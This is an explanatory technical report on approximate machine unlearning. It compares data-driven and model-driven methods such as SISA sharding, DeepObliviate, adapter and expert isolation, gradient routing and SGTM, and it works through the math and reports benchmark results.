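# Data-driven and model-driven approximate unlearning: isolating data's influence in training or editing learned parameters

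## What is approximate unlearning, and what divides data-driven from model-driven methods?

Machine unlearning removes the influence of chosen training data from a machine-learning model. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 2015 paper by Cao and Yang, and most of the early work to privacy law, especially the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which lets people demand the erasure of their personal data. Requests have since widened to include copyrighted books, poisoned or mislabelled examples and, in language models, knowledge that could help somebody build a weapon. Training a new model without the unwanted data would meet these requests, but it would take roughly as much computation as the first training run. Approximate unlearning methods use less computation and should produce a model close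 to the retrained one.

Surveys sort approximate unlearning methods into two families. Data-driven methods either limit what the training data can affect or alter the data and train the model further. Model-driven methods change the trained model's parameters directly.

### Why deleting the record is not enough

A neural network turns an input into an output by way of millions or billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Gradient descent, the standard training method, starts them at random values and then repeats one small step many times. It takes a batch of examples, measures how wrong the network's outputs on them are (the loss), works out for every parameter which direction would make the loss smaller (the gradient), and moves all the parameters slightly that way. One step is

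w_new = w_old − η · g

where w is the whole list of parameters, g the gradient of the loss on the current batch, and η, the learning rate, a small constant. A single example can therefore shift a large share of the network's parameters at once, and it does so again on every pass through the data. Thousands of other examples shift the same parameters. No parameter holds one person's record, and erasing that record from the database leaves every parameter where it was.

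An operator also cannot remove an example's influence by simply subtracting the update it caused, because later updates depended on that one. Suppose a model has a single parameter w, starting at 0, and outputs w whatever the input. The loss is ½(w − y)², where y is the right answer, so the gradient is w − y, and the learning rate is ½. Training on example A, with y = 4, moves w from 0 to 2. Training next on example B, with y = 2, leaves w at 2 because the gradient is zero. Subtracting A's step to forget A would return w to 0, but training on B alone would have moved w from 0 to 1.

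*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) gives this dependence of later steps on earlier ones as one reason why unlearning is hard. Another reason is that training is random. Batches are drawn at random, in an order that changes from pass to pass, and parallel hardware adds more randomness. Training twice on the same data can therefore produce different parameters. Different datasets can also produce the same parameters, so matching parameters alone do not prove which data a model was trained on.

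### The retrained reference

The full training set D has two parts. The forget set F is the data whose influence the operator wants to remove, and the retain set R is the rest. A model trained from scratch on R alone is the retrained reference, the standard for judging unlearning. Data filtering, which leaves unwanted data out of training, produces this reference if the filter catches everything in F. The reference is strictly a distribution of models, because training is random and different runs can produce different models.

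Exact unlearning produces a model with the same distribution as the retrained reference. In *Position*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) define approximate unlearning as requiring only that the two distributions be within a chosen tolerance of each other, under a chosen measure of distance. That measure may compare parameters or only behaviour. In *Machine Unlearning*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) call unlearning "strong" when the parameters are close and "weak" when the final outputs are close.

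One widely used version borrows from differential privacy, a framework for limiting how much a computation's output gives away about any single record. Write U for the unlearned model and V for the retrained reference, both random. The procedure achieves (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every set S of possible models,

Pr[U ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[V ∈ S] + δ

Pr[V ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U ∈ S] + δ

This means that no outcome is much more likely under unlearning than under retraining, or the other way round. The number ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ is a small allowance for cases where that limit fails. When both are zero, the distributions are identical and the unlearning is exact.

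The guarantee is useful only when ε and δ are small. Suppose an auditor flags models that look as if they had trained on F, and flags 20 percent of retrained models by chance. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the auditor would flag at most about 23 percent of unlearned models, so the test can barely tell unlearned models from retrained ones. With ε = 3, the first inequality allows any figure up to 100 percent.

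Numerical closeness to the reference's parameters is not enough, because the parameters can still reveal that a deleted example was used in training. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020), which framed the (ε, δ) condition for removing single examples, shows this with a linear model that has one weight per training example, nonzero only if that example took part in training. A procedure that shrinks the deleted example's weight almost to zero ends up very near the reference, but the tiny remaining weight still shows that the example was used. The paper's method therefore adds a random term to the training loss, large enough to hide what remains.

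The reference also defines successful forgetting, which often changes a model's behaviour very little. Triantafillou and colleagues use Feldman's score for how much a model has memorised one example, which is the probability that a model trained on all of D gets the example right, minus the same probability for a model trained without it. A photograph of a cat labelled "chair" scores high, because a model trained without it would be unlikely to produce that label. An ordinary photograph of a cat scores low. After perfect unlearning, the model should still recognise the ordinary cat, since the other cats in R are enough to teach it, so a model that suddenly fails on everything in F has moved away from the reference.

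This standard fits a request to delete particular records better than an attempt to remove a whole subject from a language model when F holds only samples of it. Triantafillou and colleagues propose calling the deletion of specific examples "untraining" and keeping "unlearning" for removing the entire concept behind them, where the right reference is a model trained without any example of that concept. The two goals coincide if F contains every such example. Yoon and colleagues, by contrast, would reserve "machine unlearning" for deleting a precisely specified forget set. They would class RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which disturbs a language model's internal activations on forget-set text, as "obfuscation". The wider use of "unlearning" is too common to avoid, but anyone who claims that such a method has "unlearned" something should state which reference the result is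 supposed to match.

Estimating the distance between whole distributions of large models is rarely practical, so researchers rely on a few indirect measures:

- Loss or accuracy on the forget set shows how well the model still predicts the removed examples. The same figure on the retain set shows how much damage the procedure did elsewhere.
- Membership inference is a test that guesses from a model's behaviour whether an example was in its training data. After good unlearning it should do no better on the forget set than it does against the retrained reference.
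- A relearning test trains the unlearned model further, typically on forget-set material, and records how fast the removed knowledge returns. A quick return points to residual influence, meaning any effect of the forget set that someone can still detect or recover.

### How the surveys divide the methods

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning*, separate exact from approximate unlearning by whether the procedure retrains. They then divide approximate methods into data-driven and model-driven families by what the procedure manipulates.

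Their data-driven family has two branches. Data isolation splits the training set into shards, trains a sub-model on each and combines the sub-models' outputs. To handle a removal request, the operator corrects only the sub-model whose shard held the data, using a few gradient steps or partial retraining. In data modification, the operator changes the data after the model has been trained, for instance by giving the forget set random labels or constructing noise that raises the loss on an unwanted class, and then trains the model a little further on the result.

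On the model-driven side Li and colleagues list four branches:

- Influence-based methods estimate, from first and second derivatives of the loss, how far the forget set moved the parameters, and then move them back.
- Fisher-based methods put a cheaper quantity, the Fisher information matrix, in place of the second derivatives, and add noise to the corrected parameters.
- Distillation-based methods train a "student" model to imitate the original model, the "teacher", on everything except the forget set.
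- Gradient-based methods go back over the steps of the original training run and correct them for the forget set's absence.

Xu and colleagues had made nearly the same distinction a year earlier, between "data reorganization" and "model manipulation". Data reorganization includes obfuscation (adding misleading examples and training further), pruning (sharding the data and retraining the affected sub-models) and replacement (training on a transformed version of the data so that later deletions take little computation). In model manipulation, shifting adds a calculated correction to the parameters, replacement swaps in precomputed parameters, and pruning deletes some parameters.

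Xu (2024), in *Machine Unlearning for Traditional Models and Large Language Models*, keeps those three model-side classes under the heading "model-based" and calls the data side "data-driven", with branches for poisoning, partition and augmentation. It classifies methods for language models separately, by whether they tune the parameters or leave them unchanged and work through the prompt. Another survey, *A Survey on Machine Unlearning* (2024), calls its branches "data-oriented" and "model-oriented", so all four surveys make much the same split under different pairs of names.

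Approximate unlearning methods are also classified in other ways. *SoK* (2026), short for "systematization of knowledge" in security research, grades them by the strength of their mathematical guarantees. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) sorts language-model methods by whether they aim to remove knowledge or only suppress its expression. Its suppression class includes both fine-tuning on incorrect labels, which is data-driven, and RMU, which is model-driven. Readers can learn how a method operates from the data/model distinction, but very little about how thoroughly it removes anything.

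### Where the line blurs

Sharded retraining is the clearest borderline case. In SISA, the method of Bourtoule and colleagues, the operator deletes the unwanted examples from their shard and retrains that shard's sub-model. Li and colleagues count this as exact unlearning and reserve data isolation for sharded methods that stop short of full retraining. Xu and colleagues classify SISA as data reorganization. These classifications are compatible because Xu and colleagues treat exactness as a target, separate from the technique used to pursue it, so SISA can be exact in its result and still work by isolating data. However, SISA is exact only relative to its own training procedure, since it reproduces a sharded ensemble retrained on R rather than one network trained on all of R.

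Amnesiac unlearning, a method by Graves and colleagues, has been classified less consistently. Li and colleagues describe it as logging the parameter updates that involve the forget set during training, subtracting them later, and also fine-tuning on random labels. They class it as data modification. Xu and colleagues list it under both data obfuscation and model shifting. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning*, describe only the subtraction and call the method exact. They also call DeltaGrad exact, while Li and colleagues place it among the gradient-based approximate methods. The exact label is hard to defend for amnesiac unlearning, because subtracting logged updates gave 0 in the one-parameter example above, where retraining gave 1. DeltaGrad does not retrain in full either; it uses cached parameters and a quasi-Newton approximation to remove the forget set's gradients.

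Data modification raises a more general difficulty because it also changes parameters. Fine-tuning on random labels is ordinary gradient descent and can move every weight in the network. Li and colleagues introduce approximate unlearning as "directly altering the model parameters", which describes only one of the two families they go on to list. Gradient ascent, a common method for language models, fine-tunes on the forget set with the sign of the loss reversed so that the model gets worse at predicting it. Random labelling keeps the loss and changes the examples instead. Xu treats gradient ascent as a continuation of model-based unlearning, which seems right, although it closely resembles random labelling.

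The two families differ in what the operator specifies. In a data-driven method, the operator chooses which examples training uses, in what form, and which part of a model they may affect, then leaves ordinary training to find the parameters. In a model-driven method, the operator specifies the parameter change itself or an objective designed to produce it. Distillation is hard to classify this way because it is also a training run, but its defining choice is which of the teacher's outputs the student should copy.

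None of the three main taxonomies has a class for training one network with removable modules, an approach that became prominent after those surveys appeared. A removable module is a designated group of parameters that holds the influence of chosen data and can later be deleted. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) builds such modules by masking gradients during training, so that each kind of data updates only its assigned region of the network. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) refines the idea by having examples labelled for forgetting update only the designated parameters, which the operator sets to zero after training.

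Although that last step resembles Xu and colleagues' model pruning, this report classes removable modules as data isolation because they fix the location of the relevant parameters in advance. Pruning has to find those parameters after ordinary training has already spread the data's influence. Cloud and colleagues also compare deleting a region of the network to dropping one of SISA's sub-models. This classification extends Li and colleagues' scheme, and they don't make it themselves. Their survey places a similar method by Golatkar and colleagues, which keeps user data in a separate set of weights and forgets it by zeroing them, among the Fisher-based methods, which are model-driven.

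The table lists the branches with this addition. It also has a row for language-model edits such as gradient ascent and RMU, which are model-driven but don't fit neatly into any of the four model-driven branches.

| Subfamily | What the method acts on | When | What the operator must store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data isolation with shards | Which sub-model each example can affect | Before training, then on the affected sub-model at each request | The shards, all sub-models and often saved intermediate states |
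| Data isolation with removable modules | Which parameters each example can update | During training, with deletion afterwards | Labels for at least part of the data, and a record of the designated parameters |
| Data modification | Labels or content of the examples used in further training | After training | The forget set or a substitute for it, usually some retain data; for amnesiac unlearning, logged updates |
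| Influence-based | Parameters, through a correction from derivatives | After training | Training data, or a matrix of second derivatives computed in advance |
| Fisher-based | Parameters, through a cheaper correction plus noise | After training | The retain set or its Fisher matrix |
| Distillation-based | Parameters of a student model | After training | The original model as teacher, and usually data for training the student |
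| Gradient-based | Steps of the original training run | After training, from records made during it | Intermediate parameters and gradients |
| Language-model edits such as gradient ascent and RMU | Parameters, through a reversed loss or disturbed activations | After training | Forget-set text and usually some retain-set text |

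## How does splitting the training data limit what has to be unlearned?

Splitting the training data into shards, each with its own sub-model, confines an example's influence to the one sub-model that trained on it. The standard version is SISA (Sharded, Isolated, Sliced and Aggregated training), by Bourtoule and colleagues. SISA unlearns an example exactly by retraining the affected sub-model. Approximate methods replace that retraining with something that takes less computation.

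### SISA step by step

1. The operator divides the training set at random into S shards, with each example in exactly one of them.
2. The operator trains one sub-model per shard. The sub-models exchange no gradients or parameters.
3. Within a shard, training proceeds by slices. The sub-model trains on slice 1, and the operator saves a checkpoint (a copy of its parameters). It then continues on slices 1 and 2 together, with another checkpoint, and so on until it has trained on the whole shard.
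4. To classify a new input, every sub-model predicts a label and the majority wins.

To delete an example, the operator finds its shard and slice, loads the checkpoint saved just before that slice was added, removes the example and repeats the remaining training stages. The other sub-models stay as they are.

Slicing reduces retraining less than sharding does. If a shard has four slices and every stage makes the same number of passes, the stages cover one, two, three and four slices, for a total of ten units of work. Deleting from slice 4 means repeating only the last stage, or four units, while deleting from slice 1 means repeating all ten. The average over the four slices is 7.5 units, so slicing cuts the work by a quarter. With R slices, an average deletion repeats 2/3 + 1/(3R) of the shard's full training, so the speedup is always less than 1.5 times. The only drawback is the disk space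 slicing uses, since Bourtoule and colleagues found no loss of accuracy once they had adjusted the number of passes.

SISA unlearning is exact because only one sub-model was trained on the deleted example, and that sub-model resumes training from a checkpoint saved before the example was used. The operator then runs the same procedure that would have run if the example had never been in the dataset. The new ensemble therefore has the same distribution as a SISA ensemble trained on the retain set, provided that the deletion request does not depend on how the data was assigned to shards.

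The voting rule also affects whether unlearning is exact. Bourtoule and colleagues also tried a controller model that learns which sub-model to trust on which input, but the controller needs its own training data, so data would have to be unlearned from it too. The gain in accuracy was too small to justify that.

### How the saving fades

With 10 shards, one deletion affects one shard, so the operator repeats a tenth of the training. Several deletions at once usually affect more than one shard. The probability that a given shard is unaffected is 0.9 for one random deletion and 0.9^k for k of them, so the expected number of affected shards is 10(1 − 0.9^k).

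| Deletions in one batch | Shards affected, on average | Saving over one full retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 times |
| 5 | 4.1 | 2.4 times |
| 10 | 6.5 | 1.5 times |
| 30 | 9.6 | 1.04 times |
| 50 | 9.95 | almost none |

Bourtoule and colleagues also found experimentally that the speed-up ended when the number of requests reached about three times the number of shards. Handling requests one by one does not avoid the problem, because each request then takes about a tenth of the computation of a full training run, and 50 requests take about as much as five full runs. An operator who could wait would use less computation by retraining once for all 50.

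An operator who knows which people are likely to ask for deletion can concentrate their data in a few small shards. Bourtoule and colleagues simulated a company with users in three countries, each with its own deletion rate. Grouping users this way reduced the expected retraining, but accuracy fell from 95.7 to 94.4 percent because the shards were unequal in size.

### What sharding costs in accuracy

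More shards make deletion faster, but each sub-model learns from less data. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, Bourtoule and colleagues measured a 4.63-fold speed-up for 8 deletion requests on Purchase, a dataset of shopping records, and a 2.45-fold speed-up for 18 requests on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. Accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points on both.

On ImageNet, a much harder task with 1,000 image classes, the same set-up gave a speed-up of only 1.36 times for 39 requests. Top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose right label is among the model's five best guesses, dropped by 19.45 points. The small speed-up is expected, because 39 random requests affect about 17 of the 20 shards. Accuracy fell because splitting the data into 20 shards leaves each sub-model only about 64 images per ImageNet class, compared with roughly 3,000 per digit in SVHN. Averaging the sub-models'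 full predictions instead of counting votes cut the average top-5 loss on ImageNet from 16.14 points to 11.77.

Pretraining does more to limit the loss of accuracy. Bourtoule and colleagues started every sub-model from a network already trained on ImageNet and sharded only CIFAR-100, a smaller image set. With ten shards, top-1 accuracy fell by about 4 points and top-5 accuracy by less than 1 point. However, the guarantee of exact unlearning then covers only CIFAR-100, because every sub-model retains the influence of the ImageNet pictures and retraining a shard cannot remove it.

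### Taking a few steps instead of retraining

In *Descent-to-Delete* (Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi, 2020), the operator keeps the old model, takes a few more gradient steps on the remaining data and adds random noise before publishing the result. The method needs a convex loss. In the simplest case the loss is strongly convex, which means that it curves upward everywhere like a bowl and has a single lowest point, θ*. Gradient descent then approaches θ* at a guaranteed rate. After T steps from a starting point θ₀,

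distance(θ_T, θ*) ≤ ((M − m)/(M + m))^T · distance(θ₀, θ*)

where m is a lower limit on the loss's curvature and M an upper limit. If M is nine times m, each step leaves at most 0.8 of the previous distance.

The old model is a good starting point because deleting one of n examples moves the optimum by at most 2L/(mn), where L limits how steep the loss on any one example can be. With L = 1, m = 0.1 and n = 1,000, that is 0.02. Fourteen steps from the old model are then enough to guarantee ending within 0.001 of the new optimum. Starting afresh from a distance of 1 would take 31 steps, so the operator saves a little over half the work in this example. The saving grows with the dataset, because deleting one example among many moves the optimum less.

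The noise then hides the remaining gap between the updated model and a retrained one. If both are within 0.001 of the optimum, they are at most 0.002 apart. Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every parameter then gives (ε, δ)-unlearning with ε of about 1 and δ = 0.00001. More steps would shrink the gap, so less noise would be needed.

Errors do not build up over a long series of requests, because each round of steps shrinks the error left by the previous round. In the example, the next deletion starts at most 0.021 from its optimum, and fourteen steps are again enough. By contrast, Neel and colleagues point out that the error of Guo and colleagues' certified removal grows linearly with the number of requests. One condition of Neel and colleagues' method is that the operator starts each update from the previous noise-free parameters and keeps them secret. A stricter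 variant saves only the noisy parameters and needs some extra steps.

Only one of Neel and colleagues' algorithms partitions the data. It splits a random sample of the dataset into parts, optimises a separate model on each, averages their parameters and adds noise. After a deletion, it takes gradient steps only on the parts that changed. Because each part is small, it can take more steps with the same amount of computation. The basic algorithm works on the whole dataset. Neither algorithm has a guarantee for deep networks, because their losses are not convex.

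### Stopping the retraining early

*DeepObliviate* (He, Meng and colleagues, 2021) trains a single deep network. The operator splits the data into B blocks, trains on them in a fixed order and saves the parameters after each. To delete an example from block d, the operator restores the checkpoint from before block d, retrains on that block without the example, and then retrains on the later blocks.

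After retraining on each block, the operator compares the change the block made to the parameters with the change it made in the original run. He et al. call the summed absolute difference between these changes the residual memory of the deleted example. In their experiments, it fell steeply over the first few blocks and then levelled off. The method fits a decaying curve to the residual memory and stops retraining when the slope drops below a threshold. The operator then adds the total change that the original run made over the remaining blocks to the retrained parameters, a step called stitching. Deleting one example typically meant retraining on 1 to 8 percent of the blocks.

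Stitching can make a small error permanent, as the one-parameter model from the previous section shows. Suppose example A (right answer 4) comes first and many copies of B (right answer 2) follow. The original run goes to 2 and stays there. Without A, the parameter moves from 0 to 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, and keeps approaching 2. If the operator stops retraining at 1.875 and stitches on the original run's later changes, which are all zero, the parameter stays at 1.875, whereas further retraining would have kept shrinking the gap.

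He et al. tested whether DeepObliviate left traces of deleted data by planting a trigger, a small pattern that makes the model give a wrong answer, in the examples to be deleted. On CIFAR-10, a set of images in ten classes, the trigger worked about 80 percent of the time on the original model, 14.6 percent after DeepObliviate with the looser stopping threshold, and 11.6 percent on a retrained model. DeepObliviate removed nearly all of the trigger's effect, though slightly less than retraining did.

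In exchange, the operator keeps a full-strength model. With equal storage and a single deletion, He and colleagues report these results:

| Dataset | Method | Accuracy | Speed-up over retraining | Cost of each prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | SISA, 50 shards | 90.4% | 73 times | 50 times |
| SVHN | DeepObliviate | 94.9% | 75 times | 1 time |
| ImageNet | SISA, 10 shards | 59.5% | 15 times | 10 times |
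| ImageNet | DeepObliviate | 74.1% | 14 times | 1 time |

A single deletion is the most favourable case for both methods. When He and colleagues deleted 1,000 ImageNet pictures from one block, the speed-up fell to about 7 times and accuracy to 68.9 percent, compared with 72.8 percent for a retrained model. Deletions scattered over several blocks require more retraining. If a deletion from one block requires retraining on 20 percent of the blocks, deletions from five blocks require retraining on about 57 percent on average.

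### Requests that depend on the model's outputs

SISA's guarantee assumes that deletion requests are independent of the random split. Gupta, Jung and colleagues (2021) point out in *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* that people may request deletion because of what a published model reveals about them, and the model's behaviour depends on the split.

They prove that the guarantee can then fail completely. Suppose a dataset holds exactly two copies of every example and is split at random into three shards. Each sub-model is a lookup table that gives the right label for examples in its shard and a blank for all others. The majority vote is right only when an example's two copies landed in different shards, which happens two times in three. If someone then requests the deletion of every example that the ensemble gets right, each remaining example has both copies in one shard. Two of the three sub-models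 return a blank for it, so the ensemble gets every remaining example wrong. Retraining from scratch would split the remaining data afresh and get about two thirds of it right.

No sub-model in this example retains any deleted data, but the old split reveals the deletions because the surviving examples are exactly those whose copies landed in the same shard. Gupta and colleagues show that no ε, however large, satisfies the unlearning condition here if δ and the allowed chance of failure are both below one quarter. They also attacked ordinary image networks whose sub-models were public, guessing that each example belonged to the shard whose sub-model was most confident about it. After they deleted the examples they had assigned to half of the shards, the targeted sub-models differed detectably from the rest. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (2026) still lists this dependence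 of deletions on earlier outputs as a limitation of the usual definitions.

Gupta and colleagues repair this by applying differential privacy to the random draws that decide the shards, which leaves the training data itself unprotected. The operator draws each shard independently and publishes only a noisy version of the vote, so the outputs reveal little about which examples share a shard. Deletion requests based on those outputs can then depend only slightly on the split, and the original guarantee still holds with larger ε and δ. Each answered query uses part of a fixed privacy budget. When the budget runs out, the operator has to retrain everything on a new split.

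Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the constants in their theorems are too large to be useful in most realistic settings. In their experiments, however, modest noise during training, far less than the theorems require, defeated their own attack with a small loss of accuracy. The basic version of Descent-to-Delete doesn't need this added noise during training, because it draws fresh noise after each request.

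SISA has a separate weakness even when deletion requests are independent of the outputs. Neel and colleagues cite an attack by Chen and colleagues in which an observer compares the model before and after a deletion and infers whose data was removed. Matching a retrained model does not prevent this, since a retrained model would also differ from the model before the deletion.

### One adapter or expert per portion of data

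Training and serving twenty full copies of a large language model would be very expensive. *DP2Unlearning* (2025) notes that extra shards increase the computation needed for training and inference and make the sub-models more dissimilar, which lowers the ensemble's performance. Recent designs therefore share one frozen base model and isolate data only in the parts added to it, which are often small sets of extra weights called adapters. *DP2Unlearning* describes one such method, APA, which retrains only the adapters whose shards held the deleted data. It criticises APA for generalising poorly, scaling badly to large datasets and using a lot of memory.

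*Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Choromanski and colleagues, 2024) presents S3T, which removes the need to retrain after most deletion requests. The operator trains the adapter in the model's top layer on slice 1, freezes it, trains the next layer's adapter on slices 1 and 2, and continues downwards. To delete an example from slice 3, the operator switches off the adapters for slice 3 and all later slices, leaving only adapters that were trained without that example.

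A deletion from slice 1 would switch off every adapter, so the operator trains several copies with the slices in rotated orders. With four slices, the orders are 1-2-3-4, 4-1-2-3, 3-4-1-2 and 2-3-4-1. After a deletion from slice 1, the last copy still keeps what it learned from slices 2, 3 and 4. After a further deletion from slice 2, the third copy still keeps what it learned from slices 3 and 4. Full retraining is necessary only when some shard has no working copy left.

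Isolation reduced accuracy only slightly in language-model fine-tuning. With Llama2-13B, a model of 13 billion parameters, Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues report 51.6 percent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, against 51.8 percent for ordinary fine-tuning. The gap was sometimes larger: Llama2-7B scored 43.0 instead of 46.3 percent on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. They measured deletion time only on image models. For 1,000 requests, SISA took 2.8 times as long in total as their method and full retraining took 25 times as long, not counting the time their method needed to train extra copies in advance.

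S3T, which Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues call exact, removes all influence of the deleted example. But the resulting model doesn't match one retrained on the retain set, because S3T discards the rest of the affected slice until the next full retraining, while the retrained model would still learn from it. The guarantee also covers only fine-tuning data, because the base model stays frozen.

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) isolates much larger portions of data in a mixture-of-experts model, where each layer holds several parallel sub-networks (experts) and a router picks a few of them for each token. Training starts from a public model with 7 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens of web text. Each data owner copies the public expert and trains the copy on 50 billion tokens of their own data, keeping the public expert and all shared parameters frozen. Because every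 copy is trained alongside the same frozen public expert, the copies can later be combined without any joint training. The full version has eight experts and 37 billion parameters, of which 20 billion are active for any token.

Removing a dataset means deleting its expert and the matching row of the router, with no further training. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, performance dropped on news writing and hardly changed on other tasks. A four-expert version of FlexOlmo averaged 47.8 across 24 tasks, compared with 36.9 for the public model alone. A mixture-of-experts model trained jointly on the same data averaged 51.5, but used about twice the computation. With the same computation as FlexOlmo and half the data, the joint model scored 46.3.

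The guarantee has two gaps. First, the 47.8 average includes an optional step that tunes the whole router on public text chosen to resemble each owner's data. Through this step, a dataset can slightly influence router rows that remain after its expert is removed. Skipping the step lowers the average to 46.7 but separates the datasets more cleanly. Second, every expert depends on the public data, so removing any of that data exactly would mean rebuilding the entire model. Deletion also works on whole datasets, so to remove one document and keep the rest, the owner has to retrain the expert on roughly 50 billion tokens.

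Keeping each data source in its own parameters makes it easier to remove, but *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this hinders learning across sources. The paper instead trains shared neurons jointly with removable ones. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) moves hazardous knowledge into removable experts.

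## How can one network be trained to hold chosen data in removable parts?

Gradient routing trains one network so that labelled forget data updates only a removable module. In the simplest version, a mask m holds a 1 for every parameter that the current example may change and a 0 for the rest, and the training step becomes

w_new = w_old − η · m · g

with m and g multiplied entry by entry. The mask affects only learning. The network still uses all its parameters to predict the forget data, so the removable part can build on general knowledge stored elsewhere. A SISA sub-model, by contrast, has to learn everything from its own shard.

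Cloud and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2024, tried it on a language model with 28 million parameters trained on children's stories. The forget set was every story that mentioned forests, trees or woodland, a fifth of the data. They added extra neurons to some layers and trained the model from scratch, reducing or reversing the updates to those layers' original neurons on selected words in the forget stories. Then they deleted the extra neurons and trained very briefly on the retain set to repair the damage.

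When every forget story had a label, data filtering gave the most robust removal. When some labels were missing, gradient routing removed more than filtering did, but it made the model worse on the retain set, and the damage grew with the amount of data routed.

In a larger test, on a model with 700 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "RNA", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting those neurons harmed the model broadly, raising the loss by 1.94 on ordinary web text and by 1.69 on hazard-related biology text. After 32 repair steps on web text and a little retraining on two of the biology documents, the loss was 0.18 above its original level on biology and 0.03 above it on web text. The larger increase on biology, which appeared only after the repair, shows that the deletion had removed something specific to biology.

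### Why unlabelled examples settle in the same parameters

An operator who can label the whole forget set could leave it out of training, so gradient routing removes data better than filtering only when the labels miss part of the forget set. A filtered model then learns from every example the labels missed. Under gradient routing, much of what the model learns from those examples tends to end up in the removable parameters, an effect Cloud and colleagues call absorption.

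In a first experiment, researchers trained a model with 303 million parameters and restricted the updates from the word "California" to one dimension of its internal activations. After training, the words most closely aligned with that dimension also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although the researchers had not restricted the updates from those words.

The proposed explanation is that labelled examples build features in the removable region, and these features are also active on related unlabelled text, where they already supply part of the right prediction. That leaves less error to correct, so training is less likely to store the same information in the other parameters.

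Suppose a model with two parameters predicts forget-set text with the sum a + b, where a is removable and b is not, and the right answer is 1. The loss is ½(a + b − 1)², the learning rate is ½, and both parameters start at 0. Two labelled examples, which may change only a, raise it to 0.5 and then to 0.75. An unlabelled example then updates both parameters. The remaining error is 0.25, so each parameter rises by 0.125 and the sum reaches 1. Further unlabelled examples change nothing, and deleting a leaves b at 0.125. If the labelled examples were instead filtered out before training, the unlabelled ones would train b alone, and b would approach 1 as they accumulated.

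This works only if the removable part is active on unlabelled text. Cloud and colleagues also tested DEMix, an older design that has one expert for the forget set and a second for everything else, and runs only one of them on each story. Unlabelled forget stories went to the second expert, which learned from them as a model would from poorly filtered data. So if any labels were missing, deleting the forget expert failed to remove the knowledge.

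### The training rules of SGTM

Shilov and colleagues refined gradient routing into SGTM (Selective Gradient Masking) in December 2025. Their models are transformers, the standard architecture for language models, which consist of a stack of blocks. Each block has attention heads, which carry information between positions in the text, and an MLP, a layer of neurons that processes each position separately. SGTM reserves a few attention heads and MLP neurons in every block as forget parameters. All others are retain parameters.

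The operator labels training text as forget data if a classifier confidently assigns it to the unwanted domain, and as retain data if the classifier confidently assigns it elsewhere. The remaining text has no label.

| Data | When the model predicts | Parameters updated |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled forget data | All parameters are active | Forget parameters only |
| Labelled retain data | Forget parameters are set to zero | Retain parameters only |
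| Unlabelled data | All parameters are active | All parameters |

The rule for labelled retain data prepares the network for the deletion by training the retain parameters to work without the forget parameters. The rule for unlabelled data allows absorption. After training, the operator permanently sets the forget parameters to zero.

SGTM also changes where the mask applies. Training computes gradients backwards from the loss, layer by layer. Cloud and colleagues masked the gradient as it passed through chosen neurons, which also kept it from reaching earlier layers through those neurons. The weights applied to those neurons' outputs could still change, so some forget data leaked into parameters that the operator would keep. SGTM computes every gradient normally, then discards those of the retain parameters before the update.

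Even with perfect labels, the result is not exact unlearning, because the forget set still influences the retain parameters indirectly. No forget example updates them, but unlabelled retain data passes through the forget parameters. What those parameters have learned from the forget set changes the errors on this data, and therefore the updates to the retain parameters.

### SGTM compared with data filtering

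Shilov and colleagues first trained models with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget set. The removable part of each block was one of its 32 attention heads and 64 of its 2,048 MLP neurons. To imitate labelling errors, they moved a chosen share of the Spanish stories into the unlabelled data.

At every labeling error rate above zero, SGTM removed more Spanish than filtering did. When the labels missed 1 percent of the Spanish, SGTM ended with almost the same loss on Spanish as a model that had seen none. Its English was slightly worse, about as good as the filtered model's after 80 percent of training.

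They also measured how much Spanish leaked into the retain parameters. With 20 percent of the Spanish unlabelled, the model trained on 144 million Spanish tokens (words or word fragments) without any mask. After the deletion, it predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, which is a leakage of 0.7 percent. By the same measure, a model trained on filtered data leaks 100 percent of the Spanish that the labels miss. SGTM's leakage stayed at or below 2 percent with up to 40 percent of the Spanish unlabelled, and it fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. Spanish is an easy case, though, because it shares few words with English and a word or two can identify the language.

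Shilov and colleagues also found some direct evidence of absorption in the same models. They fed a trained model text in both languages without masks and measured the gradients relative to parameter size. Spanish text produced much larger gradients in the forget parameters than English text did. But in the retain parameters, English gradients were only slightly larger than Spanish ones, which does not fit well with how little Spanish those parameters had learned. Shilov and colleagues suspect that the direction of the gradients matters as well as their size.

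Their second test has more realistic labelling errors. They trained models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7 percent of the text. Wikipedia's own classifier gave each article one topic, so many articles labelled as medicine or chemistry still contained biology. A weak filter left out only the biology articles, while a strict filter also left out medicine, chemistry and the environment.

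The table gives each model's loss as the share of an unfiltered model's training computation that would have been enough to reach that loss.

| Test articles | SGTM | Weak filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 1% | 5% | 4% |
| Medicine, chemistry and environment | 62% | 93% | 33% |
| Culture, geography and history | 95% | 110% | 115% |

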